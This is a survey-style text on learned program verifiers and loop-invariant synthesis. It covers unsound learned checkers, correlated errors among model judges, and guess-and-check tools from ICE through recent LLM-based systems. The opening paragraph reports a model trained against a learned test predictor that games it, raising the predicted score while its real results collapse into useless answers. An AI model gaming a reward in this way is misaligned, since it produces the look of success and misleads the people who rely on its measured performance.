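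Training a model against a verifier is a stronger form of search. Reddy and Karmakar trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, using a simple learned predictor of test results as the reward. The predicted score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true score rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, as the model began producing very short, useless answers. When they kept refitting the predictor on the real test results of a tenth of the model's recent programs, the true score ended at 0.40, close to the 0.46 they got by rewarding real test results. Each figure comes from a single training run.

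Refitting and keeping the search short both limit the damage. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N times f, where N is the number of candidates and f is the false acceptance rate. For ten candidates and f = 0.1 percent, that is at most one percentage point. The most complete remedy is a verifier with no false acceptances. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts unit tests and model judges with a proof checker. More computing power cannot separate true from false acceptances by tests or judges, whereas a user with a proof checker can keep sampling until something passes. Wilf and colleagues use proof checking in training. One model proposes specifications, another writes programs with proofs in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and only programs that Verus accepts become training data. On one benchmark,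 their 3-billion-parameter model solved 66 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 34 percent for the same method without newly proposed problems.

### Why agreement does not settle it

Sultan and colleagues required ten matching answers, but this does not remove errors that a model repeats every time. Suppose a model always approves 1 percent of wrong programs, approves another 10 percent half the time, and never approves the rest. Requiring one approval would let through 6 percent of wrong programs, requiring ten out of ten would let through 1.01 percent, and requiring a thousand out of a thousand would still let through 1 percent.

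Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

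*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The paper's ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had r = 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they counted as about 1.4. They also erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8 percent of the time would both be wrong on about 5 percent of items, instead of 0.64 percent.

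Adding votes can even make errors more likely. Iyengar tested eight model judges on about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change cut the rate by a quarter.

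The best response is to combine judges that make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that small and frontier models shared few errors, and that adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But by majority vote, the mixed group was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent). None of these experiments involved program verification, where the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller.

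### Proving the network itself sound

A proof that the network is sound would make sampling unnecessary. Undecidability does not rule out such a proof for a particular network, and the proof is trivial for a network that always answers "unknown". It becomes difficult when the network approves programs.

Soundness depends on what a program does when it runs, so proving a verifier sound requires an exact mathematical definition of every construct in the programming language. Most proofs about neural networks don't need such definitions. A typical one shows that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes the network's label for it, a property that can be specified using only the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

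The proof tool must also handle the network's size and its range of inputs. The shortest program in the SV-COMP termination set is 45 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^225 sequences of that length, far too many to try them all. The proof would have to rely on some regularity in how billions of weights respond to programs, and show why that regularity tracks the programs' behaviour.

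In 2016, Bielik and colleagues wrote that no automatic tool could prove even an ordinary analyser correct in this sense. They also wrote that standard machine-learning models are nearly impossible to interpret and therefore hard to verify. They learned rules that an expert can read, written in a small programming language with branches but no loops. Their method does not guarantee that the rules are right for every program, and they left that proof to others.

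The most promising reply is to make the learned part smaller. If a learned interval rule, such as the one for y = y + 2, is a short formula, an SMT solver can check, for all integers at once, that the rule leaves out no possible value. No comparably short statement explains why a large network is right to approve a whole program.

### When a measured error rate is enough

Many uses of program analysis do not need soundness. Lu and Lagaisse describe learned detectors as a way to decide which functions or code changes people should review first. For that purpose, a tool has to give reviewers a better order than the one they would otherwise follow.

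An unsound tool can leave fewer bugs behind than a sound one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 programs are faulty and engineers have time to inspect 500. A sound verifier proves 7,000 programs correct and returns "unknown" for the other 3,000, which include all the faulty ones. If the engineers inspect 500 of these at random, they will find about 17 faulty programs and miss about 83. If they instead inspect the 500 programs that a learned detector ranks as most suspect, and 60 of those are faulty, they will miss only 40. They would probably do better still by using the detector to rank the 3,000 unproved programs.

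Some analysers are unsound by design. PROTON's fallback check, for example, gives many more answers at the risk of an occasional wrong proof. Sultan and colleagues also cite work by Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn on finding infinite loops in code bases of millions of lines. That analysis uses under-approximation, so it considers only behaviours the program really has. It can miss infinite loops, but any loop it reports is real, and engineers are more likely to keep using a tool that doesn't waste their time on false alarms.

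A measured error rate is a reasonable basis for such decisions when the test programs resemble the ones in use, nobody selects programs because they pass, and an occasional miss is acceptable. The second condition often fails in security work. An attacker with a copy of the detector can keep rewriting malicious code until it passes, and the error rate on ordinary code is a poor guide to how long that will take.

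## How does a learned guess become a proof?

A user who cannot accept any false "holds" verdicts can still use a learned model if the model only proposes certificates and a fixed checker decides whether to accept them. Researchers call this guess-and-check. For a loop, the certificate is an invariant, which must meet the start, preservation and exit conditions.

### Why a bad guesser does no harm

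Let C be a checker that takes a program P, a property φ and a candidate certificate, and either accepts or rejects. C is sound if it accepts only when P has φ. The combined system gets candidates from a guesser and passes each one to C. It returns "holds" as soon as C accepts one, and "unknown" if time runs out first.

If C is sound, the combined system is sound too. Whenever the system answers "holds" for P, C has accepted some candidate for P, so P has φ. This argument holds for any guesser, including a neural network, a random number generator or a person trying to get a faulty program approved.

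An invariant checker is sound if its solver checks the three conditions correctly. The start condition guarantees that the invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop. If the invariant is true after k iterations and another iteration begins, the loop condition is also true, so the preservation condition guarantees that the invariant is true after k + 1 iterations. By induction, the invariant is true after every iteration. If the loop ends, the exit condition guarantees that the assertion is true.

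Repeated guessing is safe with a sound checker, unlike repeated sampling against an unsound verifier, because a sound checker can reject a million bad invariants without any risk of a false proof. Learning affects only which programs the system proves and how long the proofs take.

The specification, the translation of the program into formulas and the solver are not learned. A mistake in the translation or the solver can still cause a false "holds", and *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists known soundness bugs in SMT solvers among the threats to its results. Guess-and-check also doesn't guarantee completeness, since a rejected invariant shows only that this guess fails to prove the program correct.

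### Four guesses at the running example

When a condition fails, the guesser can use the solver's counterexample to improve its next guess. Here is how this could work for the program that adds 1 to x and 2 to y while x < n, with states written as (x, y, n).

| Guess | Condition that fails | Counterexample | What the next guess must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = 2x | Exit | (5, 10, 3) | Exclude this state |
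| y = 2x and x < n | Start | (0, 0, 0) | Include this state |
| x ≤ n and y ≤ 2n | Preservation | (0, 2, 1) leads to (1, 4, 1) | Exclude the first state or include both |
| y = 2x and x ≤ n | None | None | The proof is complete |

The guess y = 2x wrongly allows the state (5, 10, 3). This state is a negative counterexample, which means the invariant must exclude it. The second guess does exclude it, but it also excludes the program's starting state when n = 0, because x < n is then false. That starting state is a positive counterexample, which the invariant must include.

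The third guess is consistent with both states but fails preservation. It holds in (0, 2, 1), but one iteration leads to (1, 4, 1), where it fails because y exceeds 2n. This pair is an implication counterexample, which means that an invariant that includes the first state must include the second. The guess also fails at the exit, for example in the state (1, 0, 1), so a different checker might have returned a negative counterexample instead. The last guess fits everything collected so far and passes all three checks.

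None of these counterexamples shows a bug in the program, because no run reaches (5, 10, 3) and (0, 0, 0) is a harmless starting state. But if a chain of implication pairs led from a positive state to a negative one, the chain would be a real run that violates the assertion, and no invariant could exist.

### Learning from implications

Early learners used only positive and negative examples, which most machine-learning algorithms expect. In *ICE* (2014), Garg, Löding and colleagues showed that such examples are not enough. Suppose the running example had the weaker assertion y ≥ 0, and the learner guessed "0 ≤ y ≤ 2". This guess holds at the start and implies the assertion, but the body does not preserve it, since (0, 1, 1) leads to (1, 3, 1). A checker limited to positive and negative examples has to label one of these states. Marking (1, 3, 1) as a state to include rules out the correct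 invariant "y = 2x and x ≥ 0", while marking (0, 1, 1) as a state to exclude rules out another, "y ≥ 0". Garg and colleagues report that earlier tools chose arbitrarily, which could keep the learner from ever finding an invariant.

Their framework, whose name stands for examples, counter-examples and implications, passes the pair to the learner without labelling either state. The learner, which has no access to the program, must find a formula that includes every positive state, excludes every negative state and respects every pair. In one of their examples, the checker must handle an array in C code, but the learner receives only the values of three integer variables, and the required invariant is short.

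The framework can also guarantee that the search succeeds. Each counterexample rules out the current guess, so a learner whose guesses always fit the collected data never repeats one. If the learner has finitely many formulas to choose from and at least one is a sufficient invariant, it will eventually find such an invariant. Garg and colleagues extended this to an infinite family of formulas by searching larger and larger finite parts of it. Their formulas combine constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c using "and" and "or". For each logical structure and range of constants, an SMT solver looks for a formula that fits the counterexamples. The guarantee assumes unlimited time and a checker that always reaches an answer.

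This learner would never finish on the original running example. From any state with x ≤ n and y ≠ 2x, the loop ends with y ≠ 2n, so when x ≤ n, a sufficient invariant must be equivalent to y = 2x. No finite combination of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c can express this, because the line has slope 2. The method can use more general constraints, but a person has to choose the family of formulas.

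Garg and colleagues' tool found invariants for all of the roughly 30 small programs it was tried on, taking at most 14 seconds for each. Some of these programs were easy, and for six of them the formula "true" was enough. The researchers also built a learner for properties of arrays and lists, such as being sorted.

### Decision trees

A later version, ICE-DT, replaced constraint solving with decision-tree learning, a standard machine-learning method. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues trained a tree to separate the states to include from those to exclude. Each branching point compares a quantity, such as x − n, with a threshold. People choose the quantities, and the algorithm learns the thresholds and the shape of the tree. If y − 2x were one of the quantities, a tree could express the running example's invariant with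 three tests: x − n ≤ 0 must be true, y − 2x ≤ 0 must be true, and y − 2x ≤ −1 must be false.

The usual tree-learning algorithm chooses the test that best separates positive from negative examples, but the states in implication pairs have no labels. ICE-DT labels them as it builds the tree. When it labels the first state of a pair positive, it labels the second positive too, and when it labels the second negative, it also labels the first negative. The finished tree therefore always fits the data. ICE-DT also omits pruning, which normally simplifies a tree but introduces a few errors on the training examples. Such errors are often acceptable in a classifier, but a formula that contradicts a known counterexample is certain to fail the check.

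ICE-DT found invariants for every program in a set of about 50, taking no more than 60 seconds on each. The earlier constraint-based learner ran out of time on five and took about five times as long on the rest. The researchers had not expected a heuristic that never reconsiders its choices to succeed every time. ICE-DT needed to consider the implications when choosing tests, since a version that ignored them failed to converge even on some simple programs.

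Programs with several loops or functions need several invariants at once. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (2017) extends the decision trees to this case, with an introductory example that needs 12 invariants. Its counterexamples can require a third state to be included whenever two given states are. This is useful for function calls, where the state after the call depends on both the state before it and what the function returns. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) addresses checkers that cannot always decide whether a guess is right. When such a checker cannot prove a guess, it returns information about why, which the learner uses in place of an ordinary counterexample.

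### Code2Inv

The ICE learners start from scratch on each program and ignore its text. *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (Si, Dai and colleagues, 2018) presents Code2Inv, a system designed to read the program and apply what it learned from earlier programs. Code2Inv turns the program into a graph that records its syntax, the order of execution and the links between uses of the same variable. A graph neural network converts each node into a list of numbers by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. A second network then builds a formula piece by piece, using the relevant parts of the graph at each step.

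No one had a large collection of correct invariants to train on, so *Code2Inv* (Si, Naik and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A reward only for a correct invariant would almost always be zero, so the system rewards a guess according to the share of collected counterexamples it satisfies. With the three counterexamples from the table, y = 2x would earn 2/3, because it wrongly includes (5, 10, 3). The system calls the SMT solver Z3 only when a guess satisfies all the collected counterexamples. If Z3 finds a new counterexample, the system adds it to the collection, which lowers the reward for repeating that guess.

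This reward only roughly approximates correctness, like the learned predictor in Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, but a wrong formula that earns the full reward leads only to another solver call.

One of the programs sets x to −50 and leaves y unspecified, then adds y to x and 1 to y for as long as x is negative. The assertion is that y ends up positive. The formula "x < 0 or y > 0" is a sufficient invariant, because x can go from negative to non-negative only if y was positive. Code2Inv found it after 26 calls to Z3, while the search-based tool LoopInvGen crashed after 1,119.

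On 133 small C programs, Code2Inv found invariants for 106, compared with 100 for ICE-DT, 77 for LoopInvGen and 73 for a tool based on random search. It also made far fewer solver calls, but that count is a poor measure of speed because it excludes the time spent training the network. A reviewer in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (2018) pointed out that Code2Inv was allowed up to 12 hours per program, while ICE-DT needs less than five seconds for most. In the 2020 version, Code2Inv took two hours or less on 90 percent of the programs it solved.

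The long running times come from training a network with random initial weights on each program until Z3 accepts a guess. There is limited evidence that learning carries over from one program to another. Si and colleagues made 100 variants of each program by renaming variables and adding variables and statements, then trained on 90 of them and tested on the other 10. Training reduced the number of solver calls, but the test programs were near copies of the training programs, so this doesn't show that the network can help with a new algorithm.

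People also specify the grammar of possible invariants and provide the checker. A new grammar can extend the system to other kinds of formulas. With a grammar that allowed products of variables, Code2Inv solved five of seven problems the researchers had designed, while two specialised solvers solved none of them. But Code2Inv cannot handle programs with several loops, function calls or recursion. The same NeurIPS reviewer added that invariants about integers are of limited use without invariants about the heap, the memory where programs keep linked data structures.

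### Continuous logic networks

A logical formula is either true or false in a given state, so a near miss gives no hint about how to adjust its constants. Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *CLN2INV*, replace the truth value with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly. For the comparison t ≥ u, this number is

S(t ≥ u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−B(t − u + ε))),

where B sets how sharply the value changes and ε slightly shifts the threshold. With B = 20 and ε = 0.2, the value is about 0.98 when t equals u, 0.12 when t is 0.3 too small, and almost 0 when t is 1 too small. One version of the method turns "A and B" into the product of the two values, and "not A" into 1 minus the value of A. A continuous logic network is a formula translated in this way, with some of its constants left open for training. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can then adjust these constants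 in small steps.

For the running example, a suitable template is w₁x + w₂y = b. The tool runs the program on random inputs and records states such as (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4) for x and y. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b to bring the formula's value close to 1 in all recorded states, which can give 2x − y = 0. The tool then turns the result back into an ordinary formula and checks it with Z3. The check is needed because the recorded runs contain only states the program reaches, so they can show that a formula is too narrow but not that it is too loose. For example, the bound x ≤ n + 1000 fits every run, but together with y = 2x it fails the exit condition.

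Ryan and colleagues prove that their translation is "sound and complete", but these words mean something different in verification. Soundness here means that the continuous value approaches the formula's original truth value as B grows and ε shrinks in the right proportion. It does not mean that the learned formula is an invariant, which only Z3 can establish.

The tool's templates come from hand-written rules that collect constants and conditions from the program text and combine them with "and" and "or". Ryan and colleagues tested it on the Code2Inv programs, after removing nine that no sound tool could prove because their assertions fail on some permitted inputs. The tool found invariants for all 124 remaining programs, in 1.1 seconds on average. With a limit of one hour per program, LoopInvGen solved 104 and Code2Inv 90. With training switched off, the new tool still solved 91, which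 suggests that simple rules were enough for most of the test set. Training mattered more on 12 harder problems that the researchers wrote. The full tool solved each in under 20 seconds, while Code2Inv and LoopInvGen solved none within an hour. *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks (Extended Version)* (2020) extends the approach to invariants that involve products and powers of variables.

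### Results on harder programs

Each of these groups compared the tools under its own conditions. Fan and colleagues later ran all three on the same machine, with a limit of ten minutes per program. They used a corrected version of the 133 Code2Inv programs, 180 newer ones, and 54 harder ones they adapted from problems in a competition for logic solvers.

| Tool | Code2Inv set (133) | Newer set (180) | Harder set (54) |
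| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICE-DT | 128 | 111 | 8 |
| CLN2INV | 120 | 94 | 2 |
| Code2Inv | 106 | 85 | 4 |

ICE-DT, the oldest of the three and the only one that uses no neural network, solved the most programs in every set. On the Code2Inv set, its successful runs took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 46.5 for Code2Inv and 0.2 for CLN2INV. All three solved few of the harder programs. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that even these are generally simpler than real software.

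*BALI* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2026) attributes the weaknesses of earlier machine-learning methods partly to overfitting and dependence on training data. This cannot explain the failures of ICE-DT, because it learns only from counterexamples to its guesses about the program at hand. A more likely cause is that it must build the whole invariant from a fixed list of quantities. Fan and colleagues add that on complex problems, the learner can accumulate so many counterexamples that it struggles to find a formula that fits them all. They still kept ICE-DT as a fallback in their tool, LimICE, for when its main guesser, a language model, leaves out part of the invariant.

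## What have language models achieved in finding loop invariants?

A language model, such as the one in LimICE, can read the program's text and write an invariant in any form. A checker tests every invariant the model proposes, so the open question is how much they help.

What language models have achieved in finding loop invariants depends on how success is measured. An invariant is correct if it is true in every run. It is sufficient if the verifier can also use it to prove the assertion. It saves time only if the proof is faster with it than without it. *INVBENCH* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loop with the assertion x ≠ 145. The invariant x > 0 is correct but insufficient, because it allows x = 145. The invariant "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" is sufficient, because 145 leaves a remainder of 5.

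### Early results

Pei and colleagues were the first to evaluate language models on this task, in 2023. They compared each model's invariants with the output of Daikon, a tool that runs a program on test inputs and reports conditions that were true in all the runs. Wei and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot show that an invariant is correct. If every test of the running example used n ≤ 10, Daikon could report x ≤ 10, and a model would get credit for repeating it. The comparison also rejects some correct answers. For an integer a, a > 0 and a ≥ 1 are equivalent, but a model that gave one when Daikon gave the other would be marked wrong.

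Kamath and colleagues avoided these problems in their 2024 tool, Loopy, which has Frama-C check the guesses. Loopy collects clauses from many answers and filters them with an older algorithm called Houdini, which assumes all the clauses together, deletes any that fail the start or preservation condition, and repeats until the rest pass. Suppose a model's answers for the running example contain the clauses y = 2x, x < n, x ≤ n and y ≤ 2n. Houdini deletes x < n, which is false at the start when n = 0. The other three pass together, although y ≤ 2n would fail the preservation check on its own, and they are enough to prove the assertion. No single answer has to be right, as long as the answers together contain the necessary clauses. If they don't, Loopy shows the model the checker's errors and asks it to repair the invariant.

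### One guess and two checks

Wei and colleagues wanted to measure the models themselves, so their procedure asks for only one guess per program. The guess consists of a place in the code and a condition that should be true there. UAutomizer then works on two questions in parallel:

- Is the guess true whenever a run reaches that place?
- Does the assertion hold if UAutomizer assumes the guess, which means that it ends any run at the point where the guess is false?

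If the assertion fails even under the assumption, the procedure returns "fails". If UAutomizer proves the guess and also proves the assertion under the assumption, the procedure returns "holds". Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

The researchers prove that this rule is sound if UAutomizer is. An assumption can only cut runs short, so any run that violates the assertion despite the assumption is also a run of the original program. The answer "fails" is therefore correct whether or not the guess is true. The answer is "holds" only if UAutomizer has proved that the guess is true in every run. In that case the assumption cuts no run short, so a proof that uses it also covers the original program.

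A proof needs both checks. If a model guesses the formula "false", the assertion holds trivially because assuming "false" ends every run at the loop, but the guess fails the first check. The procedure also rejects any guess that would change a variable, such as a += 1, because inserting it would change the program.

This rule accepts more guesses than the three conditions. In the running example, y = 2x fails the exit condition because it needs the extra clause x ≤ n. UAutomizer can still prove that y = 2x is true in every run, assume it, and find x ≤ n by itself. But each check is a full verification problem, which may take as long to solve as the original one.

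### Are the proofs faster?

The 2025 study used 226 SV-COMP programs, all of which UAutomizer can solve alone within ten minutes, half of them in less than 30 seconds. It tested seven models and included their response times in the results. On the easy half, OpenAI's o3 did best, giving a correct invariant for 40 percent of the programs. It sped up verification for 28 percent of the half, by a factor of 1.37 on average, which made the average speed-up over the whole half 1.09. On the hard half, o3 gave correct invariants for 29 percent of the programs but sped up verification for none, and no model sped it up for more than one program.

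Better invariants would have helped more. On a sample of 100 programs, UAutomizer finished 1.86 times as fast on average when given the invariants it had found in an earlier run.

The study also compared UAutomizer with three complete tools that rely on language models. These were Loopy, LaM4Inv, which filters and combines clauses from several answers, and LEMUR, which prompts the model for more invariants when a check takes too long. The table shows how many programs each tool solved within 10 seconds and within 600 seconds.

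| Test programs | Tool | Tool, 10 s | Tool, 600 s | UAutomizer, 10 s | UAutomizer, 600 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaM4Inv's own set (316) | LaM4Inv | 144 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy's own set (469) | Loopy | 0 | 403 | 372 | 413 |
| LEMUR's own set (47) | LEMUR | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| InvBench, hard half (113) | LaM4Inv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 113 |
| InvBench, hard half (113) | Loopy | 0 | 50 | 0 | 113 |
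| InvBench, hard half (113) | LEMUR | 32 | 73 | 0 | 113 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that tools based on language models did not yet have a significant advantage over UAutomizer. The first two rows are the best evidence because UAutomizer solved at least as many programs there as each tool, usually much faster, on test sets that the tool's own developers put together.

The other rows show less because the choice of programs determined UAutomizer's results in advance. LEMUR's set contains only programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve in 600 seconds, while the hard half of InvBench contains only programs that UAutomizer had solved in 30 to 600 seconds. LaM4Inv's zeros may also arise because its code needs undocumented preparation steps for new programs.

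To test LEMUR more fairly, the researchers randomly picked 50 programs that UAutomizer had not solved, and LEMUR solved 12 of them. This is stronger evidence for language models than any of the speed-ups, because it suggests that they can help a good verifier prove more programs.

*Quokka* is the 2026 version of the same work, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. It tests nine models on 866 SV-COMP programs and reports that its procedure consistently outperforms earlier verifiers based on language models. This does not contradict the 2025 conclusion, which was about UAutomizer. Quokka beats LEMUR by a wide margin, solving 353 programs that LEMUR doesn't. More than a third of these have several loops, which give LEMUR many more candidate invariants to try and places to put them. Wei and colleagues credit Quokka's simpler design, in which the model proposes only one invariant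 and the two checks run in parallel.

The gain over UAutomizer itself is much smaller. GPT-5.2 gave correct invariants for 710 of the 866 programs. With a 60-second limit, its guesses led to answers for 681 programs, including 21 that UAutomizer could not solve alone in that time. With a 500-second limit, the gain was one program, probably because the researchers wanted to measure speed and so again chose programs that UAutomizer can solve given enough time. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the same guesses would help with programs that UAutomizer can't solve.

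The number of correct invariants also predicted this gain poorly. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's correct invariants from 710 to 764, but the gain at 60 seconds fell from 21 programs to 20. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the number of correct invariants to 639.

Wrong guesses explain only about a tenth of GPT-5.2's failures. In the rest, at least one of the two checks ran out of time. In one program, a loop adds up fifth powers and also increments two counters, c and y, which both start at 0 and rise by 1 in each iteration. A model guessed c = y, which a person can easily confirm, but the verifier failed to prove it in time. In another program, the assertion was y² − 2x + y = 0 and the guess was x = y(y + 1)/2. These are the same equation rearranged, so proving the guess was no easier than proving the assertion.

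### Recombining parts of failed guesses

A failed guess at a loop invariant often contains some of the right clauses. Clause2Inv, a tool that Cao and colleagues published in 2025, therefore prompts the model only for simple comparisons without "and" or "or". A separate component combines these clauses into candidate invariants, and an SMT solver checks the candidates. Wang and colleagues call the three steps generate, combine and check. If a candidate is false when the loop starts, the tool prompts the model for clauses that fit the starting state better. If an iteration of the loop can make the candidate false, the tool stores the counterexample and includes it in a prompt. If the candidate is too weak to prove the required property when the loop exits, the tool prompts for stronger clauses.

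For the running example, the model might supply y = 2x, x < n and x = n. Houdini could not use the last two, because neither is true throughout the loop. Clause2Inv can join them into "y = 2x and (x < n or x = n)", the invariant the proof needs.

Clause2Inv solved 312 of the 316 programs in LaM4Inv's benchmark, and LaM4Inv solved 309, according to *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). UAutomizer, the best conventional tool, solved 299 of these programs in ten seconds when Wei and colleagues tested it, about 13 fewer than Clause2Inv. On 50 programs whose properties involve products or powers of variables, Li and colleagues found that Clause2Inv solved 42 and LaM4Inv solved 25, with both using GPT-4.1 to guess invariants.

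Breaking up the problem helps only if the pieces belong to one invariant. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) asked GPT-4o for a separate formula to meet each of the start, preservation and exit conditions, then asked it to merge the three. This solved at most 8 percent of their 210 problems, whereas asking for the whole invariant solved 49 percent. The model found a valid formula for every condition in 26 problems, but merged them successfully in only 15 of those.

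Such formulas carry little information, because each condition is easy to meet alone and the hard part is finding one formula that meets all three. For example, the formula "true" always meets the start and preservation conditions, and "false" always meets the exit condition, but combining them does not produce an invariant.

### Locating the faulty step

Akhond and colleagues also tested whether the models could repair a wrong invariant. GPT-4o repaired 6 percent of its wrong invariants when given the condition that had failed, and 16 percent when also given the values from the counterexample. Mistral Large, the other model in this test, repaired 4 and 7 percent. In one case, a guess failed for n = −1. The model changed it to allow −1, and the new version failed for n = −2. After further repairs, the model returned to its first guess and repeated the cycle.

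GPT-4o mostly revised its formula to handle only the current counterexample, whereas ICE-DT fits each new formula to all the counterexamples so far. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may generalise better from a counterexample.

LORIS, a tool by Li and colleagues, gives the model a different kind of feedback. When a condition fails, LORIS prompts the model to write a step-by-step argument that the condition holds. A second session of the model translates each step into an implication between simple formulas, and the solver Z3 checks whether the implications are valid. LORIS then reports the wrong step to the model and prompts it for a new invariant.

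In their example, a loop counts j up from 1 while j ≤ m. Each iteration adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, and the assertion is that a ends up between −m and m. The model correctly guessed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it left out the upper bound j ≤ m + 1. It then inferred j = m + 1 from j > m, which is true when the loop ends, and Z3 found that this does not follow. With this feedback, the model added the missing bound and the proof succeeded. When the researchers said only that the invariants were insufficient, the model replaced its good invariant with the assertion, which the loop body does not preserve.

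The translation into formulas is unreliable. Li and colleagues examined 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A bad translation can mislead the model, but Frama-C still checks the final invariant.

The researchers ran LORIS, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv five times on each of 460 single-loop C programs, and counted a program as solved if at least one run succeeded. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1.

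| Tool | Solved (of 460) | Successful runs | Average time per success | Solved, non-linear set (of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 56 s | 45 |
| LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 41 s | 25 |
| Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 12 s | 42 |

On the non-linear set, LORIS reached 47 with each of two other models. Clause2Inv reached 46 with one of them, o4-mini. With GPT-4.1, LORIS used about four times as many tokens per success as Clause2Inv, although all three tools had the same time and token limits.

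GPT-4.1 solved 305 of the 460 programs at the first attempt in at least one run, and another 140 only after feedback. These counts don't show how much of the later success came from knowing the faulty step and how much came from trying again. Testing the model with the same number of retries but no explanation would separate the two effects. The comparison also omits UAutomizer, even though 313 of the programs come from the set on which it solved almost everything in ten seconds.

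LORIS fails when the model gets the program's overall behavior wrong. In one program, the branch that negates y is unreachable, so y never becomes negative. The model treated y as possibly negative and kept repairing its invariants for that case. In other programs, when an invariant failed the preservation check, the model weakened or deleted it instead of adding the missing condition.

### Training on selected invariants

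A smaller model trained for the task could use less computation than several rounds of feedback. UAutomizer can supply the training data, since every proof it finds contains invariants. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-480B on 3,589 programs written by GPT-4o and the invariants UAutomizer found for them. Training raised the share of easy programs whose verification the model sped up from 8 to 29 percent, but did not improve its results on hard ones.

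Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the quality of the training data. In one of their programs, x starts at 0 and y at 100, and a loop adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is no longer positive. The assertion is x > y. UAutomizer's invariant lists 21 cases in about 600 characters, but the equation 5x + 3y = 300 is enough. When the loop ends, y ≤ 0, so x is at least 60 and therefore greater than y. A model trained on the long version can learn little from it about other loops.

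The WONDA method first removes redundant brackets, type conversions and clauses that are always true. A language model then proposes up to four simpler versions of each long invariant. UAutomizer checks all of them, and WONDA keeps only those that are correct and sufficient. This produced 7,284 training and validation examples.

The researchers tested the trained models on 123 hard cases from InvBench, those on which UAutomizer alone needs more than 15 seconds. They ran UAutomizer in its ordinary way alongside the two checks and used whichever finished first, so a bad guess adds no waiting time, though the parallel run uses more processors. The times in the table include the model's response time, but the column for programs sped up does not.

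| Model | Correct invariants | Programs sped up | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (UAutomizer alone) | – | – | 193 s |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 23% | 11% | 186 s |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on raw invariants | 29% | 14% | 178 s |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on selected invariants | 44% | 25% | 166 s |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on selected invariants | 43% | 18% | 163 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 37% | 163 s |

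Selecting the invariants mattered more than training itself. On easier programs, training the 4-billion-parameter model on the raw invariants lowered its rate of correct answers from 42 to 27 percent, while training it on the selected ones raised the rate to 51 percent. Similar models from other companies also improved after training on the selected data.

The 14-billion-parameter model tied with GPT-5.2 on average time, even though GPT-5.2 gave far more correct invariants. Without response times, GPT-5.2 would have averaged 156 seconds and the smaller model 162. The smaller model caught up because it answers faster and because a few very large speed-ups strongly affect the average. It sped up fewer programs than the 4-billion-parameter model, yet its average time was lower.

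GPT-5.2 sped up the verification of 37 percent of hard programs, by a factor of about 11 on average, whereas GPT-5 sped up none in the 2025 study. Part of the difference comes from the test, since Pinto and colleagues used a lower threshold for "hard", told the model which loop to work on, and left response time out of the GPT-5.2 result. Models newer than GPT-5.2 would probably do better. But of 20 cases in which UAutomizer alone ran out of time, GPT-5.2 and the best small models solved only about three per run.

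### Programs that manipulate memory

Most of the programs in these tests calculate with numbers. Real software also builds lists, trees and tables out of memory cells that point to one another, and its invariants have to describe the shape of these structures. For example, a loop can reverse a linked list by moving one cell at a time from the old list, which starts at v, to the new list, which starts at w. An invariant has to state that v and w each lead to a proper list and that the two lists share no cells. If they did share a cell, redirecting a pointer in one list could damage the other.

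Separation logic expresses this with a special form of "and". The formula P ∗ Q means that the memory splits into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. The ordinary "P and P" means the same as P, but if P describes one particular memory cell, P ∗ P is always false, because the cell cannot be in both parts.

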